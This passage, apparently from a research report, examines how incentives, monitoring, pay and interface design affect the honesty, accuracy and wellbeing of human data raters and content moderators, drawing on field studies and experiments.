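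Miceli and Posada recruited the platform workers through online groups where members shared advice, so their sample may overrepresent people who think about how to avoid bans. Their study also repeats interview material from the 2020 study, including a long quotation from the founder of the Sofia company. Adding up the interviews in the two studies would therefore overstate how much independent evidence they provide.

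### How much guessing pays

Suppose a rater thinks reply A is better but believes there is a 70% chance that the answer key lists B. If matching the key pays 10 cents and a mismatch pays nothing, the rater can expect to earn an average of 3 cents by honestly reporting A and 7 cents by reporting B.

A penalty for mismatches widens this gap. If q is the chance that the key says B, w is the payment for a match and L is the cost of a mismatch, then:

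advantage of guessing = (2q − 1) × (w + L)

With q at 70%, a fine of 10 cents doubles the advantage of guessing over honesty from 4 cents to 8. Suppose that instead of a fine, each mismatch adds one percentage point to the rater's chance of losing the job. If the job is worth $80 to the rater, about four weeks' income for the Venezuelan workers, the expected cost of a mismatch is 80 cents, and guessing is better than honesty by 36 cents. The table shows the rater's average gain or loss in cents, assuming that skipping is free.

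| Cost of a mismatch, besides the lost payment | Report A (honest) | Report B (guess) | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| A fine of 10 cents | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| A 1% chance of losing work worth $80 | −53 | −17 | 0 |

When the job is at stake, skipping is the best option, which fits Ram's advice to Teju. A rater in this position should skip any item unless they are at least 89% sure of the answer in the key. If the company also punishes skipping, raters may go back to guessing.

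Most people would give up some money to avoid lying. A rater who would give up 10 cents per item stays honest when guessing is worth 4 or 8 cents more than answering honestly, but not when it is worth 36 cents more. Someone who could quickly find similar work might lose only $10 from a ban, so a mismatch would have an expected cost of 10 cents and guessing would be worth 8 cents more. Under the same audit, one rater could therefore stay honest while a poorer one guesses.

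Checking fewer items weakens the incentive to guess. If the company checks a random 15% of items and pays automatically for the rest, the advantage of guessing falls from 36 cents to 5.4 cents. That might be low enough to keep the rater honest, but the company would also catch fewer careless mistakes.

None of the field studies measured these amounts, so the calculation shows only how the incentive works. It also suggests looking for damage on items where raters think the key probably differs from their own answer, because they gain from guessing only on those items. On easy items, the honest answer is also the safest, so gold questions with obvious answers would not reveal the problem.

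### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The fieldwork took place between 2019 and 2022, and much of it concerned images rather than chatbot replies. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers published from 2020 to 2025, calls the same behavior "performative alignment". According to the review, workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they are under threat of not being paid.

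The review shows that researchers still consider this a problem, but it adds no new fieldwork. It covers the conferences where Wang and colleagues and Miceli and Posada published their studies, so it may partly draw on the same evidence. It also leaves out journals and most work by practitioners.

Munir and colleagues also describe a newer problem. Raters increasingly check labels suggested by an AI model, and they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing. A rater could end up reporting the model's judgment even without fearing punishment.

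For *Aegis2.0* (2025), an AI safety dataset, project leaders rechecked at least 15% of items and sent annotators corrections with brief explanations. Annotators had at least one full workday between batches to correct their own labels, and they were not supposed to look at anyone else's. Time for corrections should reduce careless errors, and explanations can teach annotators the rules. But an annotator who keeps receiving corrections also learns what the leaders prefer, and could start labeling to match those preferences.

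*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked annotators to explain each of their preferences in writing. Auditors then graded the explanations as low, medium or high quality. Before a group of 500 annotators could finish training, at least 85% of its explanations had to earn a medium or high grade. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Grading explanations lets raters defend an unusual choice, which an answer key does not. However, a good writer can also defend a choice they don't believe in, and an honest rater who writes badly could lose the work.

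### The case for shared rules

Employers have good reasons to want raters to answer alike. Eva, the founder of the Sofia company, told Miceli and colleagues that problems with labels come less from laziness than from people understanding a task differently. Her annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars and graded its severity. If each used their own standard for a serious dent, software trained on their labels would learn an inconsistent mixture. Cecilia, a worker on one of the Venezuelan platforms, learned in training that a self-driving car could cause an accident if she labeled a police car as an ordinary one.

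Some disagreement is simply error. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that a labeling tool sometimes moved boxes out of place before it crashed, and a checker who knew about the fault could watch for it. Treating every label as a sincere opinion would preserve mistakes like these. Many annotators also prefer firm rules. The gas station team found it hard to work without them, and other workers said clear instructions made short deadlines easier to meet.

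These are strong arguments for writing rules down, but they don't justify penalizing raters over cases the rules don't cover. A rater can honestly apply a written rule about gravel, but can only guess at an unwritten one. The client who rejected the grass labels could have gotten consistent data by adding the rule, showing a few examples and paying to have the pictures relabeled.

### Recording doubt and disagreement

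One remedy is to let raters say they are unsure. Harvey and colleagues recommend an option for items that cannot be labeled, which would help to separate unclear instructions from inadequate data. For the strip beside the road, two such options would be useful. If raters choose "the instructions don't cover this", the client needs to write a rule. If they choose "I can't see it clearly", the client may need a better picture, because a new rule won't help.

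The company also has to decide how much to pay for an "unsure" answer. If it pays nothing, raters who need the money will guess. Suppose a match with the key pays 10 cents, a mismatch pays nothing, and "unsure" pays 7 cents. Raters would then earn more on average by choosing "unsure" whenever they are less than 70% confident of matching the key. But someone could also earn 7 cents an item by clicking "unsure" all day, compared with an average of 5 cents for answering yes-or-no questions at random. The company could guard against this by asking for a short reason and looking for people who are unsure about items that everyone else finds easy.

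Another remedy is to keep all the labels instead of only the most popular one. If six out of ten raters say "grass" and four say "gravel", the developer can train a model on the 60–40 split. Munir and colleagues favor this approach for subjective tasks. They cite research in which changing the mix of people whose views counted altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

Keeping every label has limits. Collecting several labels per item costs more than collecting one, and the split does not show whether the four dissenters were thoughtful or careless. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single answer for their project. Keeping every label also helps only if raters feel safe enough to disagree.

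Raters could also discuss difficult items. Munir and colleagues mention research on hate speech in conflict zones in which disagreement reached 71%. They argue that local experts need to talk through such cases because a label alone leaves out the context. Discussion can bring out facts that one rater missed. It can also favor senior people's views, since a new annotator may not want to contradict a team leader who will later score their goodwill. Collecting everyone's label privately before the discussion would preserve the original disagreement.

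Munir and colleagues also want platforms to let workers refuse projects without losing ratings or future work. That would reduce the pressure on someone who objects to a task, but it would not help a rater who accepts the task and disagrees with the answer key on a few items.

### Scoring methods that reward honest reports

Proper scoring rules are payment rules that, at least in theory, make honesty the best strategy when raters report probabilities. Under one of them, the Brier score, a rater states how likely it is that the key's answer is B and loses points equal to the square of the error. A rater who believes the chance is 70% expects to lose 0.21 points by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. However, the developer learns only the rater's honest forecast of the key, not that the rater prefers A.

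The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores answers without an answer key. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose raters choose between A and B, and the average prediction for A is 30%, but 40% choose it. A's score is the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.30, or about 0.29. B's score is the logarithm of 0.60/0.70, or about −0.15. Raters who chose A do better on this part of the score, even though they are the minority. Honest answers tend to score higher because people who hold an opinion usually predict that it will be more common than others predict. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

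The method's guarantee depends on many raters with similar background beliefs, each expecting the others to be honest. If they all expect one another to guess the client's answer, a lone honest rater may gain nothing. Workers who already share tips in private groups, as many of the Venezuelans did, could also agree on their answers in advance. Raters may also not trust a score they can't work out for themselves.

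Even a well-designed bonus may be too small to change what raters do. Guessing was worth 36 cents to the rater who feared losing an $80 job, so an extra 5 cents for honesty would not outweigh it. The company would also have to stop banning people for mismatches on items where the instructions leave room for disagreement.

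## Experiments with distressing and personally demanding tasks

Experiments can separate the effect of a disturbing picture from the effect of low pay or a bad manager more easily than surveys can, because researchers decide what each person sees. In most of the experiments below, online workers acted as content moderators for less than an hour. Several measured both how people felt and how accurately they judged, which none of the clinical studies did.

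### Blurring disturbing images

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked MTurk workers to sort images into categories such as sexual, violent and safe. Each worker saw nine images and had about 14 minutes for the task and a survey. Some workers saw the originals, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they could not change. The other three designs started with the strong blur but let workers reduce it, either with a slider for the whole image, by clicking to uncover small areas permanently, or by hovering the mouse over an area to uncover it temporarily.

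| Design | Accuracy compared with original images | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" by this work |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The accuracy differences for the slider, click and hover designs could be due to chance. Hovering significantly reduced overall exhaustion, and the slider significantly increased positive feelings. Negative feelings and the time workers took barely differed between designs. Das and colleagues recommend hovering.

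The evidence for less exhaustion is weak. Judging from the percentages, each design had only 30 to 38 workers, so 40% versus 18% means 12 people out of 30 versus 7 out of 38. The questions were also hypothetical, since people who had looked at nine images had to imagine how they would feel if this were their job.

Australian psychologists found no benefit from blurring in two larger experiments published in 2026. In one, they randomly assigned 309 MTurk workers to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in grayscale or with a fixed blur. Anxiety and negative feelings rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. The blur group pressed the key about 1.4 times as often as the group that saw the originals, though the difference could be due to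 chance. The blur group also reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details they could not see.

All three groups correctly flagged about 13.5 of the 14 clearest violations. This doesn't show that blurring doesn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong and had favored images that people judged similarly in every format.

The strength of the blur may explain why the two teams got different results. The Australian team used a blur weak enough for people to recognize what was in the picture, whereas the strong blur in the earlier experiment made many images hard to classify. Perhaps a fixed blur protects people only when it stops them from understanding the image, and so from labeling it properly. The teams also used different measures. One measured how exhausted people imagined a job would make them, and the other measured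 anxiety after a task.

### Seeing less or having control

Hovering hides most of the image and gives the worker control, so either could explain why it helped. Results from the other designs suggest that seeing less mattered more. Workers with the strong fixed blur had no control, but only 19% of them expected to feel drained, compared with 18% of the hover group. Workers who could click had plenty of control, yet a larger share of them expected to feel drained than in any other group. Das and colleagues suggest that all the clicking may have been tiring.

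This comparison is indirect because the researchers did not report how much of each image workers uncovered. A better test would record what one worker reveals by hovering and replay it to a second worker who has no control over what appears. If the first worker felt better than the second, control itself would be helping.

In their other experiment, the Australian psychologists let 365 people choose whether to see the images in their original form, blurred, or in grayscale. Seventy percent chose the originals, and about half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who chose blur or grayscale became just as anxious as the rest and found their unwanted memories of the images more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with, which would also explain their choice. Even so, about half of those who chose blur said it had softened the impact. If companies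 judge such a tool only by asking workers whether it helps, they could easily overestimate its benefit.

However, the choice experiment gave workers only one choice, at the start, which is a weak form of control. Hovering lets them decide again for each image and even each part of an image, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from that kind of control.

### Rewording hate speech

Designers can soften text by changing the words. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in South Korea to decide whether a fictional news site should keep or delete 100 reader comments, half of them hateful. Only 11 participants had moderation experience. For some participants, the researchers hid the name of the person or group under attack, used a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones, or did both. Participants who got both changes could click to see the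 original words. The table shows the results for the four groups of 20. Emotional balance is measured from −24 (entirely negative) to 24 (entirely positive).

| Version | Emotional balance before and after | Accuracy | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0, then 2.0 | 79% | 3.94 | 18 |
| Target covered | 10.7, then 2.7 | 75% | 3.56 | 18 |
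| Phrases softened | 10.4, then 0.2 | 80% | 3.66 | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4, then −0.3 | 79% | 3.58 | 25 |

Mood fell sharply in every group, and no version of the tool significantly reduced this fall or the rise in fatigue. With 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. As with blurring, participants' opinions of the tool were more favorable than the measured effects. Of those who saw softened phrases, 75% agreed that this had protected their wellbeing.

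Both groups that read softened phrases took about 40% longer, partly because they tried to guess the original insult. One participant said she often deleted a comment after imagining the worst version of it. Park and colleagues think the longer exposure and the effort of guessing may have canceled out the benefit of milder language.

All three groups that saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, by 0.28 to 0.38 points, a difference that the accuracy figures do not reflect. These ratings may have been reasonable for the altered text, but if a developer attached them to the original comments, the dataset would understate how hateful those comments were. Some participants who could not see the originals also kept comments containing slurs, then wanted to delete them when they later reviewed their decisions. Raters probably need to see the original comment before they rate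 its severity.

### Pleasant pictures and videos

Another approach tries to improve the worker's mood without changing the material. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) recruited 387 MTurk workers, almost all with experience as moderators, for about 45 minutes of simulated moderation. After every 20 posts they could take a 30-second break, during which some saw a baby animal or a beautiful landscape and the rest saw only the words "Take a break!"

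The pictures did not reduce stress, fatigue or distress. Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures were almost half a standard deviation more fatigued than those who saw only words. They were also more distressed, by 0.64 standard deviations when the pictures showed animals and 0.77 when they showed landscapes. Newer moderators showed no significant difference in fatigue or distress.

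Cook and colleagues suggest that experienced moderators may have compassion fatigue, meaning exhaustion from caring about other people's suffering, and that a kitten reminds them of the innocence they are trying to protect. A simpler possibility is contrast, since a puppy could make the next threat seem uglier. The researchers measured neither compassion fatigue nor contrast. Because of a survey error, participants chose one of three similar-looking links instead of being randomly assigned. The researchers also didn't ask how participants felt beforehand, so the picture groups could have been more distressed from the start. They did not report whether the pictures affected accuracy.

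Pleasant videos seemed to help in an experiment by Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*. They showed 280 MTurk workers, in seven groups of 40, ten short clips of car crashes and asked 30 factual questions, such as how many cars were involved. Six of ten negative emotions rose significantly among workers who saw only the original clips. Only irritability rose among those who also watched pleasant videos between the clips, and none rose among those who saw the crashes through a filter that made them look like cartoons.

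Lee and colleagues compared emotions before and after the task separately within each group. An emotion can rise significantly in one group but not in another even when the two groups don't differ significantly from each other. The clips were also fairly mild, because the researchers left out crashes that injured a person or animal. Pleasant videos are worth testing further, but this experiment can't show that they would help someone who watches violence all day.

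### Whether better mood improves decisions

The cartoon filter was the most effective at preventing negative emotions, but it also led to the lowest accuracy. Workers who used it answered an average of 13.2 of the 30 questions correctly, compared with 22.4 for those who saw the original clips. The strong fixed blur produced a similar trade-off. The filter and the blur also removed information that workers needed, so these results don't show that feeling better makes people careless.

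Testing whether mood affects accuracy requires changing the mood while keeping the material the same. Two of Lee and colleagues' groups nearly meet this condition. Workers who watched pleasant videos answered 21.1 questions correctly, compared with 22.4 for the original clips, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group read a message saying that their work would help prevent accidents. Nine of the ten negative emotions rose in that group, but its members still answered 22.5 questions correctly.

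So feeling better or worse made no clear difference to accuracy. But the experiment could not reliably detect a gap between groups smaller than three or four questions, and counting cars is a fairly objective task. Mood might matter more when raters judge whether a reply is cold or a joke is cruel. A developer could test this by showing some raters pleasant videos before this work and comparing their labels with other raters'.

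### How repeated exposure might change judgments

Some moderators told researchers that terrible things had come to seem normal. This numbing is one of several ways that exposure to distressing content could change labels.

| Process | What happens | Likely effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Numbing | Emotional reactions weaken with repetition | Raters judge the same violent item as less severe over time |
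| Heightened sensitivity | Emotional reactions grow stronger with repetition | Raters judge the same item as more severe over time |
| Contrast | Raters compare each item with others they have seen recently | A threat seems mild after a murder and serious after holiday photos |
| Belief in repeated claims | Familiar claims are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for truth | Raters miss more of the false claims they have seen before, but not new ones |

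If some raters grow numb and more lenient while others grow more sensitive and harsher, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Contrast effects should fade when the mix of items changes, but numbing might last.

Park and colleagues discuss numbing and heightened sensitivity but did not measure either. The psychologist Wiktor Soral and colleagues tested for numbing in a 2018 experiment with 76 people in Poland. Participants exposed to hate speech were afterwards less sensitive to it, and more prejudiced against its targets, than other participants. This is fairly direct evidence that exposure can change a safety rater's judgments, but the sample was small and the participants were not moderators.

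Judgments can also shift without any distress. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, participants started to call purple dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it. So if a filter removes most of the worst material before raters see it, they may start to label milder items as harmful. Telling them to be consistent may not be enough, so developers should keep some fixed examples in view for raters to compare against.

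The best evidence from professional moderators concerns repeated claims. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy Prompts Protect Professional Content Moderators from the Illusory Truth Effect*, ran a field experiment with 199 employees of a moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. Seeing false claims at work increased the moderators' belief in them by about 7%. In a second field experiment, with 239 moderators, the effect disappeared when the researchers prompted moderators to think about accuracy when they first saw a claim.

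A participant in the hate speech experiment described something similar. After reading attacks on some baseball players, she began to wonder whether they had done something wrong, though her task was to judge whether the comments were hateful, not whether they were true. Such raters may be more at risk than fact-checkers, whose job already requires them to think about accuracy. A prompt would be easy to add to such tasks. However, Lin and colleagues measured what moderators believed, so it is unclear how often a mistaken belief leads to a wrong label.

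### Drawing on painful experience

All the techniques so far are meant to keep personal distress out of the work. Other researchers ask raters to draw on their own experiences, because someone who has faced discrimination may notice a hostile meaning that others miss.

In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked 30 workers on Prolific, an online research platform, to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job as a secretary and one for a skincare product. The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had helped or hurt them. After rating the texts, they highlighted passages and explained how their background had influenced their view. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five workers also gave an hour-long interview.

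The exercise led some people to reconsider their judgments. One woman rated the job advertisement as very fair, then realized that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in two languages. The exercise was also uncomfortable. A man of mixed heritage found it emotional to remember the pressure he felt as a child to fit in, and a white woman felt guilty about the advantages she had enjoyed.

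Some workers wrote very little, and one gave only the word "Women" as an explanation. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to scale back, perhaps because the questions were too personal or because crowd work rewards speed. That is plausible, but one interviewee said she had not stated her opinion because she thought it was obvious. If Arzberger and colleagues are right, the method has a serious weakness, because the people with the most painful experiences may be the least willing to describe them.

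There was no comparison group, so some workers might have changed their minds simply from reading the texts twice. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) included one in *Activating the Annotator*. They asked 104 annotators to rate the harmfulness of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a scale from 1 to 5. Before seeing the posts, 60 annotators read about a local dispute on the same theme and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own experience for about five turns. A language model then turned the conversation into a short first-person story, which they could reread while they worked. The other 44 annotators skipped these steps.

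| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Median session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |

The averages aren't perfectly comparable, because 60% of the annotators in the conversation group rated posts about immigration, compared with 45% of the others. But the conversation group gave higher harm ratings to 25 of the 30 individual posts, which the difference in topics can't explain.

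Whether these labels are better depends on what the developer wants. The posts had no correct ratings, and Munir and colleagues chose them because people with different backgrounds would read them differently. They see the lower agreement as a success, since it suggests that the conversation brought out different views instead of pushing everyone toward the same answer. For posts about gender, the ratings became more spread out, but the average hardly changed. A developer who needs one consistent rule would see the lower agreement as a failure.

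Some of the increase could also come from annotators guessing what the researchers wanted, since someone who has just been asked about discrimination may feel they should find some. The model might also have changed the emphasis of a person's story, and the annotator would then have worked with that version in front of them.

Several annotators told the chatbot about discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited the conversation to five turns and did not press people for more detail on sensitive subjects. They argue that anyone who uses the method widely should treat emotional labor as a burden on workers. Remembering something painful may not count as emotional labor in Grandey's sense, but it can still be distressing. The experiment compared the annotators' labels but not their distress, so the size of that burden is unknown.

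Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could collect each worker's story once and reuse it for hundreds of items. This would make the method much cheaper for the developer, but raters could spend weeks working with a reminder of a painful experience on the screen. They should at least be able to hide or delete the story without losing work, and a trial should measure how they feel after the hundredth item as well as the tenth.

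### From short sessions to months of paid work

A bad mood after reading hateful comments for 20 minutes is a normal reaction and may pass within hours. Depression and PTSD last much longer, and no one knows how well a short-term change in mood predicts them. Image blurring that doesn't reduce anxiety within half an hour could still prevent some illness over a year. It could also fail to do so, or make things worse if people keep imagining what they can't see.

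Volunteers can leave when a task upsets them, while a moderator who needs the wages may have to stay. The results usually exclude volunteers who leave, so those who remain may be tougher than average. Ethics committees rightly limit what volunteers see, so the experiments can't test protections against the worst material.

Quotas could change the results too. Participants who read softened comments took 26 minutes instead of 18 and lost nothing by taking longer. For a moderator paid a fixed rate per comment, the same delay would cut hourly pay by about 31%. Under that pressure, the moderator might stop working out what the softened phrases meant, and accuracy could fall even though it held up in the experiment.

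An older study, published by Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan in 2019, came closer to real conditions. Professional moderators at Google worked with ordinary images for two weeks and then with altered ones for another two. Grayscale increased positive feelings in a group of 76 moderators, but blurring reduced them in another group of 37, and neither changed negative feelings. According to Das and colleagues, the blur irritated the moderators, even though they could hover over an image to see the original. This is a reason not to rely on the better results for hovering among MTurk workers. But all the Google moderators saw the ordinary images first, so a change in workload or material could also have affected how they felt later.

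## Experiments on monitoring, pay and rejected work

For the same labeling work, one employer might record every keystroke and refuse to pay for mistakes, while another might explain mistakes and pay by the hour. Researchers have tested such differences in experiments, some of them on ordinary labeling tasks. Most measured how workers felt or how well they worked, but not both.

### The average effects of monitoring

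Electronic monitoring means using software or devices to record what employees do, as Mercor did with its time tracker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples covering 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples. The table shows the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome.

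| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (draft) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Rule-breaking | no figure | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a study has equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, a correlation of 0.11 means the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones. At 0.19, the figure is about 65%.

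The evidence that monitoring improves work is even weaker. In their 2020 draft, Ravid's team found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on a job's core tasks, but in the version they later published, they found no evidence of a performance gain. Siegel and colleagues also found correlations of −0.01 with both the quality and the quantity of work. The margin of error for quality runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so monitoring could still slightly help or harm accuracy.

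Laboratory studies may miss much of the stress of monitoring. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in the laboratory and 0.16 in workplaces. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and did not risk losing a job if they were slow. But most of the workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, and employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, before many current tracking tools existed.

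The draft by Ravid and colleagues suggests that the reason for monitoring matters for performance. Monitoring to document work or keep people safe correlated at 0.20 with task performance, compared with 0.08 for monitoring used to judge or reward workers and −0.05 when the employer gave no reason. The correlations with stress were similar in all three cases, ranging from 0.15 for monitoring used to judge or reward workers to 0.19. No study of monitoring for training measured stress, so the draft can't show whether workers find that kind easier to bear.

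### Monitoring and cheating

The correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and rule-breaking is hard to interpret. It comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory, and relies on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues. Employers may also have started monitoring because people were breaking rules.

An experiment by Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), described in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, avoids that problem. They gave 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were being watched were more likely to cheat. The article does not give the size of the difference.

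Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do, so their own moral standards restrain them less. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. The researchers assigned surveillance at random but not the sense of responsibility, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that surveillance increased cheating. They also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash. Monitored people who felt fairly treated cheated less.

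A rater might react similarly and click through preference comparisons without reading them, because they think catching bad labels is the checker's job. Their labels would look random, while labels from a rater who guesses the expected answer would look accurate.

Other experiments found that monitoring reduces misconduct. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired people on an online platform to fill in contact forms on websites. Workers could earn a bonus by phoning the sites' owners. The researchers secretly ran the websites and the phone lines, so they could see who had skipped the work and who had claimed a bonus for a call they never made.

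Workers who learned that the employer might monitor them misbehaved less. The effect was more robust for the phone calls, where the threat was more believable, than for the forms. A message about the employer's ethics or its social and environmental values also reduced misconduct, but it had little effect on workers who had also received the monitoring warning. Those workers thought the employer trusted them less, which may explain this.

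*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an older field experiment with 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. Cheating rose when monitoring seemed weaker, although many employees did not take advantage of the change.

These results could be consistent if monitoring deters only the misconduct it can detect. Thiel and colleagues accept that cameras can stop retail workers from stealing when the workers know they would be fired. The two experiments in which monitoring worked also tested behavior an employer can verify, such as whether a call took place. A time tracker can show that a rater was away from the keyboard, but not whether a rater who chose reply A really preferred it. If monitoring also weakens raters' sense of responsibility, an employer might get more accurate timesheets but less honest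 labels. No one seems to have measured both in the same raters, so this is only a possibility.

Burbano and Chiles' workers did short online jobs for an employer they had never met, so they resemble freelance raters more closely than Thiel's employees do. This makes it hard to argue that monitoring generally increases cheating among raters. There is better support for the concern that monitoring stresses raters without improving their work.

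### Feedback and visible gold questions

In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring that gave workers feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, compared with −0.02 for monitoring without feedback. The correlation with satisfaction was also more negative with feedback (−0.31 against −0.10), and the correlation with performance was only slightly higher (0.05 against −0.02, neither clearly different from zero). These averages don't support a simple rule that monitoring is harmful when it punishes and helpful when it gives feedback.

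The content of the feedback probably matters. A message that someone is 12% slower than the team adds pressure but doesn't explain how to improve. Siegel and colleagues compare studies where workers got feedback with studies where they didn't, without separating them by what the feedback told workers. Timing may matter too. *The Invisible Eye*, a study of call centers, found that call quality was better when less time passed between assessments. This was not an experiment, so managers may have assessed employees differently for other reasons.

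The strongest evidence that checking raters can help comes from research at Amazon. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked MTurk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces. As the number of faces rose, workers missed a larger share of them and drew less accurate boxes.

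One possible reason is pay. If a photograph pays 5 cents and each box takes 10 seconds, a photograph with one face pays $18 an hour and one with 14 faces pays $1.29. Raters who earn the same for comparing two long replies as two short ones have a similar problem. The researchers also suspected that crowded photographs required too much concentration and that workers did not expect the effort to vary so much.

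They tried five remedies:

- paying for each face
- paying a bonus after the task
- splitting the work into smaller parts
- having workers improve on one another's boxes
- adding visible gold questions

Visible gold questions were the only remedy that improved quality. Like ordinary gold questions, they have preset answers, but workers find out how accurate they were as they work. Paying for each face should have fixed the low pay for crowded photographs, but it did not improve quality, which suggests that pay was not the main cause of the poor work.

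Hettiachchi and colleagues then improved the method. Testing workers both before and during the task kept quality higher than testing at only one of those points, and adding warnings and bonuses based on accuracy helped further. The final version adjusted how often it tested workers and had several levels of consequences. Workers using it drew boxes that were 7.5% more accurate than those of workers without visible gold, and 5.7% more accurate than those of workers with the basic version. The basic version therefore added less than 2%, and most of the improvement came from better-timed tests and from consequences. The experiment shows that consequences can improve labels when workers can see what they got wrong.

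Visible gold should work best for tasks with a correct answer, because in a preference comparison it could teach raters which style the developer likes. Developers could therefore use it for factual errors and clear rule violations, and leave it out of questions about warmth or taste. The choice of gold questions can bias raters even in more objective tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of search results in which visible gold worked best when the correct answers were spread evenly across the possible labels. If nine out of ten visible gold items in a safety project were harmful, raters might learn to expect harm.

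### When higher pay improves accuracy

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that MTurk workers did more tasks when each task paid more, but did not do them better. They suggested that people judge fair pay by what the employer offers, so better-paid workers did not feel better paid. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that money could improve quality in tasks where extra time or effort helps, such as proofreading. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that the early experiments used fairly easy tasks and that the differences in pay may sometimes have been too small to matter.

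A flat payment per item rewards speed, so a higher rate gives workers a reason to do more items but not to check them. A bonus for accuracy rewards checking, but it did not help in the Amazon study, even though drawing boxes around faces clearly benefits from effort. Workers also need to know what a correct answer looks like.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people on Prolific to decide whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to wheelchair users. One group got detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. Another got incomplete rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group was offered a £3 bonus for getting at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers right.

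People with the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, and people without it were right 78.2% of the time. The benefit was statistically significant only among people given detailed rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. The instructions made a much bigger difference. Average accuracy was 85.6% with detailed rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the vague standard.

The chance of earning the bonus rises with accuracy as follows.

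| Accuracy | Chance of earning the bonus | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53% | £1.58 |
| 85% | 82% | £2.46 |
| 95% | 99% | £2.97 |

Someone who improved from 75% to 85% would therefore earn 88 pence more on average. That is a good reason to try harder, but people with vague instructions could look at a ramp for longer and still not learn that it needed a handrail. The size of the incentive is unclear because the paper gives the base pay both as £4.50 an hour and as £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes. The bonus was worth more than eight times the base pay if the £4.50 was hourly, and two-thirds of it if the £4.50 was for the whole task.

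The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of clear rules. A researcher created the answer key by applying the detailed rules, so the other groups lost points for breaking rules they had never seen. For example, someone who thought a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible may have given an honest and sensible answer. But developers often score raters this way, and the result shows how much accuracy they can gain by sharing the rules behind the key. People with detailed rules also had trouble with fewer images (14 on average, versus 18 for the vague standard). Laux and colleagues describe this as a benefit for wellbeing, but the experiment did not measure stress or exhaustion.

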